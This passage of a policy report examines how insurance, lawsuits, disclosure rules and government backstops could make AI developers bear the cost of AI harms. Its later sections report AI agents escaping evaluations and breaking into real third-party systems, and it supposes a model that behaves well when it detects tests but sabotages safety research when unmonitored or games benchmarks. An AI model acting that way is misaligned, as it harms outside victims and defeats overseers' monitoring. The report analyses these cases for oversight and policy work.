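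The case becomes harder if the customer also alleges that a technician left a gas fitting loose the week before. According to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, an insurer may still have to defend a suit that combines AI and non-AI allegations. It would probably pay the lawyers at first, even if it later refused to pay the damages. If the jury blamed both the fitting and the agent, who pays could depend on the state, because courts disagree about losses that have both covered and excluded causes.

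The exclusion would make no difference if the agent had only cost the customer money, for example by promising a repair under warranty and then charging her for it. General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. The company would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a professional service, and would have to check that policy for an AI exclusion too.

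### Policies written for AI

A few companies now sell cover that names AI. Some insurers add it to a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies for failures such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much cover, and they call the current products expensive and often narrow. Trades Coverage found no standard policy, approved by state regulators, that contractors could buy to replace the cover removed by the exclusions.

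Sellers of AI insurance include AIUC, Munich Re, Vouch, Armilla and Testudo. Armilla covers model errors with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, according to Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026). Testudo planned a policy covering financial losses, injuries, property damage, defamation and accidental disclosure of private data that result from AI output. It promised customers no invasive audits. That promise makes the policy easier to sell, but the same approach left cyber insurers knowing little about their customers' security.

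A Testudo co-founder predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, which would have created a large market for his product, but no published data confirm his prediction. Insurers don't report AI policies separately from other business, so outsiders can't see how many they have sold or how much they have paid in claims. Trout and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to report these numbers, as they already do for cyber insurance. Without those figures, no one can show that the insured companies have fewer accidents.

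### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC has gone furthest in tying insurance to specific safety tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses use. To earn a certificate, a company must install particular safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in independent tests. For example, the standard requires safeguards against invented facts, including filters that check answers against source documents and citations that let users check the answers themselves. The company repeats the tests every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

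In Trout and colleagues' comparison, other AI standards require less. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a company to define how it verifies its systems but doesn't mention invented facts or set a passing score. The federal government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends specific safeguards but is voluntary. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is equally technical but concentrates on cybersecurity. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, as the report discloses, so its choice of what to compare deserves less trust than its description of what each standard contains.

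AIUC has conflicting incentives of its own. A strict standard would protect the insurers that pay the claims, but a lenient one would attract more customers. AIUC's leaders know the safety field well. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes co-founder Rajiv Dattani as a board member of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, and chief executive Rune Kvist as a former Anthropic employee. Their expertise is a reason to take AIUC-1 seriously, but only claims data can show whether certified agents cause less harm.

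An insurer's standard can eventually become law. In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify equipment. Building codes later required certified products, and courts cited the standards. If most businesses certified their AI agents, a plaintiff could argue that a company without a certificate had been negligent.

### Conditions that reach frontier developers

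Almost all of these conditions apply to businesses that use AI. AIUC-1 contains no controls for the developers of the underlying models. Testudo said it would not yet insure companies that build AI products or adapt foundation models for sale. Frontier developers need far larger policies, which insurers have been reluctant to sell.

Insurers could still influence developers indirectly. If a bank's agent fails a quarterly test because the underlying model makes things up, the bank has a reason to switch to a better model. Trout and colleagues also suggest that policies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. Businesses might then press the developer for an indemnity, which would make the developer pay for more of the harm its models cause.

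This pressure would mostly reward reliability in ordinary work. A bank's insurer has no reason to ask whether OpenAI isolates its experimental agents, because an agent's escape would rarely lead to a claim against the bank. The insurer also would not care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. A developer could therefore satisfy every insured customer and still take the risks that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

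### Do exclusions make companies safer?

An exclusion can encourage care, because it ends moral hazard by making the company pay for its own accidents. Suppose the heating company has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident like the explosion, and would always be liable for the $800,000. It could halve that chance by paying an employee $5,000 a year to review the agent's safety advice. The review would reduce expected harm by $8,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

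| Insurance | Company's yearly saving from the review | Does it pay for the review? | Most the victim could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, same premium either way | $0 | No | $800,000 |
| Full cover, $8,000 discount for the review | $8,000 | Yes | $800,000 |
| AI excluded, company has $2 million in assets | $8,000 | Yes | $800,000 |
| AI excluded, company has $300,000 in assets | $3,000 | No | $300,000 |

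The exclusion works as well as the discount when the company can pay for the harm. It is the worst option in the table for the small company, because the company still skips the review and the victim loses $500,000. The discount works for both companies, but only if the insurer can verify the review and estimate its effect, which cyber insurers found difficult.

An exclusion also can't change the behavior of a company that doesn't know about it. Kenneally says many businesses have lost cover they assumed they had, often without notice. Large companies employ people to read renewal documents, but small contractors depend on their brokers and are the least able to pay for an accident themselves.

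A company that notices the exclusion may respond by using less AI. That would improve safety where the AI was unreliable but reduce it where the AI made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. Verisk's broadest form bases the exclusion on a claim's connection with AI, so choosing a better agent or testing it carefully does not preserve coverage.

Insurers could make exclusions more useful by restoring cover for AI agents that pass independent tests. Jones Day already advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions, such as one for incidental uses of AI. An exception for tested agents would give businesses a financial reason to test, and insurers would begin to learn from the resulting claims which tests predict accidents.

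## Losses too large for private insurance

An insurer can require a business to test its AI agents before covering them. Testing helps much less if a single accident could cost more than the insurer has. Developers of frontier models already face claims larger than their known insurance cover, and a catastrophe could exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

### Why one shared model is hard to insure

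Private insurance works best when losses happen to customers independently, the insurer can estimate how often they will occur, and it can pay even the largest one. House fires mostly meet these conditions, but a flaw in an AI model that millions of people use can cause losses for many customers at once. Insurers also can't estimate how often such losses will occur, and the largest would be more than they could pay.

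Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance every year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 150. It could charge each business $15,000 a year and nearly always have enough to pay the claims.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on the same model, and a flaw in it has a 1 percent chance each year of hitting them all at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be ready to pay $10 billion. If its investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the insurer would have to collect about $600 million a year. Each business's share would be $60,000, or six times its expected loss, and few would pay that much.

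A single error in ordinary software has already caused losses at many companies at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

The odds and size of AI losses are also hard to estimate. Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) gives two examples. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Insurers have few claims between those extremes from which to calculate an average. The worst losses, such as an epidemic that a terrorist designed with a model's help, have no obvious upper limit.

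Many everyday AI losses are still insurable. A chatbot's mistakes with different customers may be fairly independent, and a company can limit how much its AI agents spend. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers were already paying some AI claims under older policies and a dedicated market would grow as it had for cyber risks. Their argument is convincing for everyday losses, but less so for a single failure that harms thousands of policyholders at once.

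### Available cover and plausible claims

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. CSIS notes that a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings because insurers understand fires and storms. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models.

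No one appears to publish how much capital insurers would commit to covering AI losses. Aon estimated the total capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. That money must also cover losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other large risks, so only a small part of it could support AI policies.

Claims against AI developers could be much larger than their insurance cover. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover. In 2023, Lloyd's estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Insurers would owe only part of that, because many victims would not be insured against it. But if an AI developer were liable for even 1 percent of the total loss, it would owe $35 billion, more than 100 times OpenAI's reported cover.

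### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. Its risk section was 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The lack of expertise is easier to fix, because insurers can hire engineers and study claims but can't easily raise trillions of dollars.

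*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also disclosed that Anthropic had given uncapped indemnities. An uncapped indemnity could cost Anthropic far more than the customer ever paid for Claude. These indemnities probably cover mostly intellectual property claims. CSIS says Anthropic and its main competitors indemnify customers against such claims but typically limit their other liability to a year's fees. A hospital whose AI system injured a patient might therefore recover little from the developer.

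Anthropic reported rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders. Companies normally pay more for this insurance once they sell shares to the public, so the increase is weak evidence that insurers are worried about AI in particular.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Sellers says insurance did not fully cover the settlement, while CSIS says Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. In either case, the company bore a large cost itself. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equals about 9 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, but a loss 100 times as large would be about nine times that revenue.

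### What a risk warning obliges a company to do

SEC rules require a company selling shares to describe the main risks of the investment. If the prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company must also report material changes to those risks after it goes public.

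A general warning doesn't excuse a company for hiding something that has already gone wrong. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned about security risks but hadn't revealed a serious flaw it had found in its social network. If Anthropic warned that its agents might escape but concealed an important escape, investors could make a similar argument.

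But disclosure rules don't require a company to reduce the risk, buy more insurance or save money for victims. Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model that needed more testing and that this could hurt its business, but this warning doesn't commit the company to any particular test. The SEC also doesn't judge whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the commission has not judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

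The filing may still affect Anthropic's duties indirectly. In *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, Lucas (2026) predicted that the filing's language would appear in litigation. Within three weeks, the nonprofits seeking to halt development at five companies had cited the insurance warning in their complaint. A plaintiff in a negligence case could also cite the filing as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the harm.

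### Paying claims from a company's own funds

OpenAI has reportedly considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. The owner supplies the capital, and the captive can buy reinsurance for some of the risk.

A captive insurer makes a developer put money aside before an accident, which could help victims if the developer later ran short of cash. It also avoids some of the moral hazard of ordinary insurance because the developer still risks its own money. But unless it buys reinsurance, a captive doesn't increase the total amount the developer could pay, and it has no outside owner who would lose money by accepting poor safeguards.

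### Compulsory cover, pools and catastrophe bonds

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. An insurer would then have to examine each developer before risking its own money. The required amount would be difficult to set. A $300 million requirement would add nothing to OpenAI's reported cover, while a $50 billion requirement might be impossible to meet and so amount to a ban on frontier development.

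Developers could instead form a pool and share one another's losses. Shipowners have insured each other this way since the 19th century. Each member of a pool has a reason to watch the others, because it helps pay for their accidents. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each would bear a large share of every loss, and the most careful company might refuse to subsidize reckless rivals. If the pool were voluntary, the developers most likely to cause an accident would be the most eager to join.

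Insurers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors receive a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds mostly cover natural disasters, and investors like them partly because a hurricane rarely coincides with a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe might well cause a crash, so investors would probably demand a higher return. The whole catastrophe bond market is also worth only tens of billions of dollars.

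The federal government could pay for losses that exceed what private insurers can bear, as it promised to do for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage and the government to share their largest losses. The government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. If total losses stay below a set level, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums (AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*).

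The act covers a cyberattack only if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, so it would probably not help after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Many proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, including the law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Congress passed the act because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. For a large commercial reactor, it now works in four steps:

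1. **Private insurance.** The operator buys $500 million of liability cover for each site.
2. **A shared industry layer.** If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. They pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth roughly $15 billion.
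3. **A cap on liability.** The operator and its suppliers owe nothing beyond those two layers. With a small surcharge for legal costs, the cap is about $16 billion per accident.
4. **Congress.** If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public. It has not promised a particular sum.

The government originally provided $500 million of cover above the private layer, but the nuclear industry's shared layer gradually replaced it after 1975. CSIS describes the government as backing both layers, though for large reactors this backing is now a promise to consider paying rather than an insurance policy.

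In return for the cap, victims of a serious nuclear accident do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the private layer. No accident has yet required the shared layer. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $50 billion, more than three times the American cap.

### Would the nuclear model suit AI?

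Congress could easily make the shared layer large enough to matter. Five frontier developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. The July 2026 industry report that CSIS cites, whose 37 authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests a pool of similar size, in the low tens of billions, along with about $500 million of private cover.

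Deciding when the pool must pay would be much harder. A nuclear accident happens at one known site supervised by one regulator, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different states, and they might argue for years about whether the model or their own software was to blame. Allen therefore wants the statute to specify the kind of failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. He cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years in a roughly $1.4 billion dispute over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war.

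The liability cap is harder to justify for AI than it was for nuclear power. Congress capped nuclear liability to start an industry that private companies would not otherwise enter, while AI developers have raised and spent enormous sums without a cap. Nuclear operators also accept strict federal licensing and inspection. If Congress copied the cap without the licensing, AI developers would get the same protection without the main obligation nuclear operators accept in return.

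### The four CSIS proposals

Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS recommends a backstop but would first improve the information insurers have. He proposes four interventions:

- **An incident database.** NIST, the federal standards agency, would collect anonymous reports of AI failures. The model is an aviation system, in which pilots receive some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A second track would make companies report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
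- **A working group on exclusions.** State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and map the gaps they leave. They would also set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020.
- **A layered federal backstop.** Congress would prepare a version of Price-Anderson for AI, with federal money available only after private insurance and an industry pool had paid.
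- **Licensed verifiers.** Governments would license independent organizations to check AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers no longer had to rely on a customer's own answers.

The database is the most useful first step, because insurers can't set sensible premiums without knowing how often AI fails and what the failures cost. They would learn less from it about catastrophes, which have not yet happened, although reports of near misses might help.

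Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five verifiers in a pilot that begins in July 2027. An Ohio bill would go much further by presuming that a company is not liable for harms within the category a verifier has checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. A developer that was merely careless could escape liability, which seems far too generous while the standards are so new.

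Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a verifier that fails many clients could still lose business to a more lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the verifiers itself. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the idea, funded Allen's research.

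### Would a backstop make developers careless?

A cap or subsidy can weaken a developer's reason to take care. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it were strictly liable for all the harm, the precaution would save it $1 billion a year in expected damages.

Now suppose Congress made the responsible developer pay the first $500 million, divided the next $20 billion equally among five developers and left the rest to taxpayers. The responsible developer would owe at most $4.5 billion, so the precaution would save it only $45 million a year. A company with $4 billion in assets would have a similarly weak incentive even without the scheme, because of the judgment-proof problem. The scheme would therefore weaken the incentives of the richest developers most.

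The pool would restore a little of this incentive. If the first developer took the precaution, the other four would each save $40 million a year, or $160 million together, so they would have a reason to insist on it. Nuclear operators created a body to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after Three Mile Island, though they also wanted to avoid stricter regulation.

The government could restore the rest of the developer's incentive by charging for its protection. In the example, taxpayers would bear $79.5 billion of the accident's losses, so a fair fee would be $1.59 billion a year without the precaution and $795 million with it. The developer would again have a strong reason to take the precaution, if officials could check that it was in place and estimate its effect.

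*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes compulsory government cover, with fees based on surveys of experts. It argues for these fees over the punitive damages Weil proposes, partly because courts' estimates would vary widely and developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. Experts would still disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, but officials could revise a yearly fee as evidence arrived. A fee could also influence a developer's decisions about the risk of human extinction, which the prospect of damages can't do.

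The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. According to CSIS, the July industry report calls it a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. A free AI backstop could encourage developers to take larger risks long before the government paid anything, so Allen's argument that it would cost nothing if it never paid a claim is true only of direct payments.

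### Which remedies need legislation

Private companies and existing agencies could adopt some of these remedies now, but those that could do the most to address the largest losses need a new statute.

| Remedy | Who would have to act | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Captives, voluntary pools and catastrophe bonds | Developers, insurers and investors | No |
| Voluntary incident database | NIST | No |
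| Working group on exclusions | State insurance commissioners | No |
| Compulsory reports of severe incidents | Congress or state legislatures | Yes |
| Licensed verifiers | Congress or state legislatures | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Congress or state legislatures | Yes |
| Industry pool with a nationwide cap on liability | Congress | Yes |
| Federal backstop | Congress | Yes |

Some of the voluntary measures would also work better with legislation. NIST can promise to remove companies' names from incident reports, for example, but Congress would have to pass a law to keep those reports out of lawsuits. A company that expects a plaintiff to obtain its report may decide not to file one.

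## Which dangers each channel reaches and which it misses

Of the dangers AI poses, existing law deals best with harm to a chatbot's users and worst with competition between developers. In the table below, "reached" means someone can already use the channel to make a developer take a precaution or pay for harm, though the developer may still win the case. "Partly" means the channel works only in some circumstances or covers only some of the harm.

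| Danger | Existing powers | Injury suits | Government purchasing | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a user | Reached: states can sue over false safety claims | Reached: families can sue | Partly: only products that agencies buy | Partly: some policies require tests, others exclude AI |
| A criminal uses a model | Partly: few rules on how well safeguards must work | Partly: causation is hard to prove | Partly: notice of weaker safeguards | Partly: far too little cover for the worst losses |
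| Agents escape from a test | Partly: California's theory is untested | Partly: many losses are purely financial | Not reached: federal terms omit internal research | Not reached: customers' insurers have no reason to ask |
| A model hides misaligned behavior | Partly: subpoenas can obtain records | Not reached: no injury yet | Partly: agencies can test what they buy | Not reached: no loss yet |
| A foreign open-weight model causes harm | Partly: American companies that offer it | Partly: American companies that offer it | Partly: agencies can refuse to buy it | Partly: American businesses that use it |
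| Developers race each other | Not reached: an order binds only the defendants | Partly: damages make haste more expensive | Not reached: developers can sell elsewhere | Not reached: a policy binds one customer |

### A chatbot harms a user

Suppose a chatbot encourages a 16-year-old with an eating disorder to stop eating, and she is hospitalized. Her parents can sue for damages, and the state attorney general can seek penalties and an injunction to protect other young users. Either case would come too late to keep her out of the hospital, but the chat logs would give the family and the state good evidence of what went wrong.

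The channels work less well against small companies. A start-up with a dozen employees can build a companion app on a model that someone else trained. If a jury awarded the family $20 million, the start-up would probably go bankrupt and pay little of it. Its general liability insurer would owe nothing if the policy contained Verisk's broadest AI exclusion. The parents could also sue the developer of the underlying model, but that company would blame the start-up's instructions to the chatbot. An injunction is more useful, because a company with no money can still obey an order to take its app offline.

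### A criminal uses a model

A hospital that loses its computers to a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. The developer may be the only one with the logs. Even if the hospital identifies the model, a negligence suit would face legal limits on liability for other people's crimes and for purely financial losses. Victims of an engineered epidemic could not expect any developer to compensate them in full.

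Officials can sometimes act before an attack, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June, but no existing power sets a clear standard for how well safeguards must work. The public therefore depends heavily on companies' voluntary precautions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism of the company's safety record. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models could help had produced worrying results, and that it had blocked potential attempts to use the models for bioweapons. He counted these safeguards among the measures that had cost the company commercially. A competitor could avoid that cost by doing less, and none of the four channels would reliably penalize it before an attack.

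### Agents escape during internal testing

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack concerns a test that OpenAI ran itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organizations are involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

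The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran another test in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An American victim could sue Anthropic, but the company might blame the institute's setup, and foreign governments are usually immune from suit in American courts.

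Victims can't sue if they don't know what happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and notified everyone affected. The search was thorough, but Anthropic decided how to conduct it. A less careful developer might have stopped after the first search, and the fourth victim might never have learned who broke in.

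State disclosure laws may not help much with internal tests. Anthropic publishes a "frontier compliance framework" to meet California's requirement for a safety plan. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. If Calvin is right, California could enforce the whole plan without affecting the tests that agents are most likely to escape from.

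### A model hides misaligned behavior

A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Suppose one behaves well whenever it detects a test, but would sabotage safety research if it detected no monitoring. If it has not yet harmed anyone, nobody can sue for an injury or make an insurance claim. A government buyer could test it and see only good behavior. An attorney general could subpoena the developer's records, but the developer may not know about the problem either.

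Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It bases this on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behavior without the company knowing. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognize tests more often than it believes.

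Three METR researchers tried to check this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

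The review also shows how little an outsider can verify. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or the company's records. After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a judge or insurer who read only the public version could have been too optimistic about it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

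METR got much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from this had been low in July, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusion. Full access would not settle everything, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

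The outside auditors promised under the White House accord will face the same difficulty. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game it. Auditors could still check that a company's monitors were running, which would have been useful at OpenAI in July, but they could not certify that a model was safe.

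Critics also doubt that evaluators are independent enough. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Its blunt October review is evidence that those ties have not silenced it. But the comparison with banks fails on the more important point, because a statute gives bank supervisors access that the bank can't withdraw.

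### A foreign model with downloadable weights causes harm

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and a criminal in Ohio downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to steal from a local bank. The bank would struggle to sue the developer, because an American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant, which usually depends on what business the defendant has sought in the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's suit against a British manufacturer that had sold its machines through an American distributor. A developer that gives its model away to anyone may have even less connection to Ohio than that manufacturer had to New Jersey.

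Plaintiffs have occasionally made a Chinese manufacturer pay. American homeowners began suing over defective Chinese drywall in 2009. One manufacturer, Taishan, ignored early suits and then disputed the courts' jurisdiction, until a judge barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States. It agreed to pay $248 million in 2019. A similar ban would mean little to a developer that earned nothing from American customers. The AI LEAD Act, the bill that would classify AI systems as products, would make foreign developers name someone in the United States to accept legal papers, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer that only published its weights from abroad.

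American companies that put foreign models into their products are much easier to sue, regulate or insure than the models' foreign developers. In April 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, began investigating the use of models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to DoorDash. The chairs acknowledged that such models can be cheaper and easier to customize, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Some government departments have banned Chinese models, but American companies may still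 use them, according to Slashdot.

In their November 20 report, the chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban on using the models in contract work could go much further than GSA's AI clause, which does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. In 2018, Congress similarly told agencies not to contract with companies that relied on equipment from the Chinese telecom company Huawei. The warning about delay is credible, since Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help smaller American carriers remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

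The proposed ban would mainly reduce the danger of spying, hidden flaws and dependence on foreign suppliers. It would not help the bank in Ohio, because the criminal doesn't need a federal contract to use the model. No court, agency or insurer can recall weights that people around the world have already copied.

### Developers race each other

Competition can lead a company to take risks it would prefer to avoid. Suppose two developers could each delay a new model by three months for further safety tests, which would reduce each company's expected damages by $3 billion. A developer that waited alone would lose $10 billion in sales, so neither would wait alone. If both waited, each would lose only $1 billion in sales and be $2 billion better off.

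Liability could fix this without any agreement if the tests saved each company more than $10 billion in expected damages. But the limits on liability make savings of that size unlikely, even when the expected harm to the public is much greater.

Developers sometimes slow down alone. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents. But Calvin complained that Anthropic, in its revised safety policy, had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

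Companies that slow down together, however, risk breaking antitrust law. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging developers to coordinate a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued those three companies and Anthropic in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to a slowdown that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object if a company slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation.

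The subscribers' case looks weak on the public facts. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must describe facts that suggest an actual agreement, and public support for a proposal is not clearly a promise to carry it out. They would also have to prove that the alleged agreement cost them money.

A real agreement among AI companies to slow down would run a much greater risk of breaking antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defense because antitrust law assumes competition is good for the public. Companies can use safety as an excuse to limit competition, and agreements to slow innovation can be dangerous. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring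 to delay pollution controls. Winning antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer might advise an AI company against even a sincere agreement.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Both had a point, since companies can share a method for isolating agents with little antitrust risk, but agreeing on when to release models is riskier. The Justice Department can promise not to sue over a plan, but private plaintiffs still could.

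The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defense. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Congress designed it mostly to help companies produce more, so it would be an awkward basis for slowing AI production. President Trump is also unlikely to approve such an agreement. He rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

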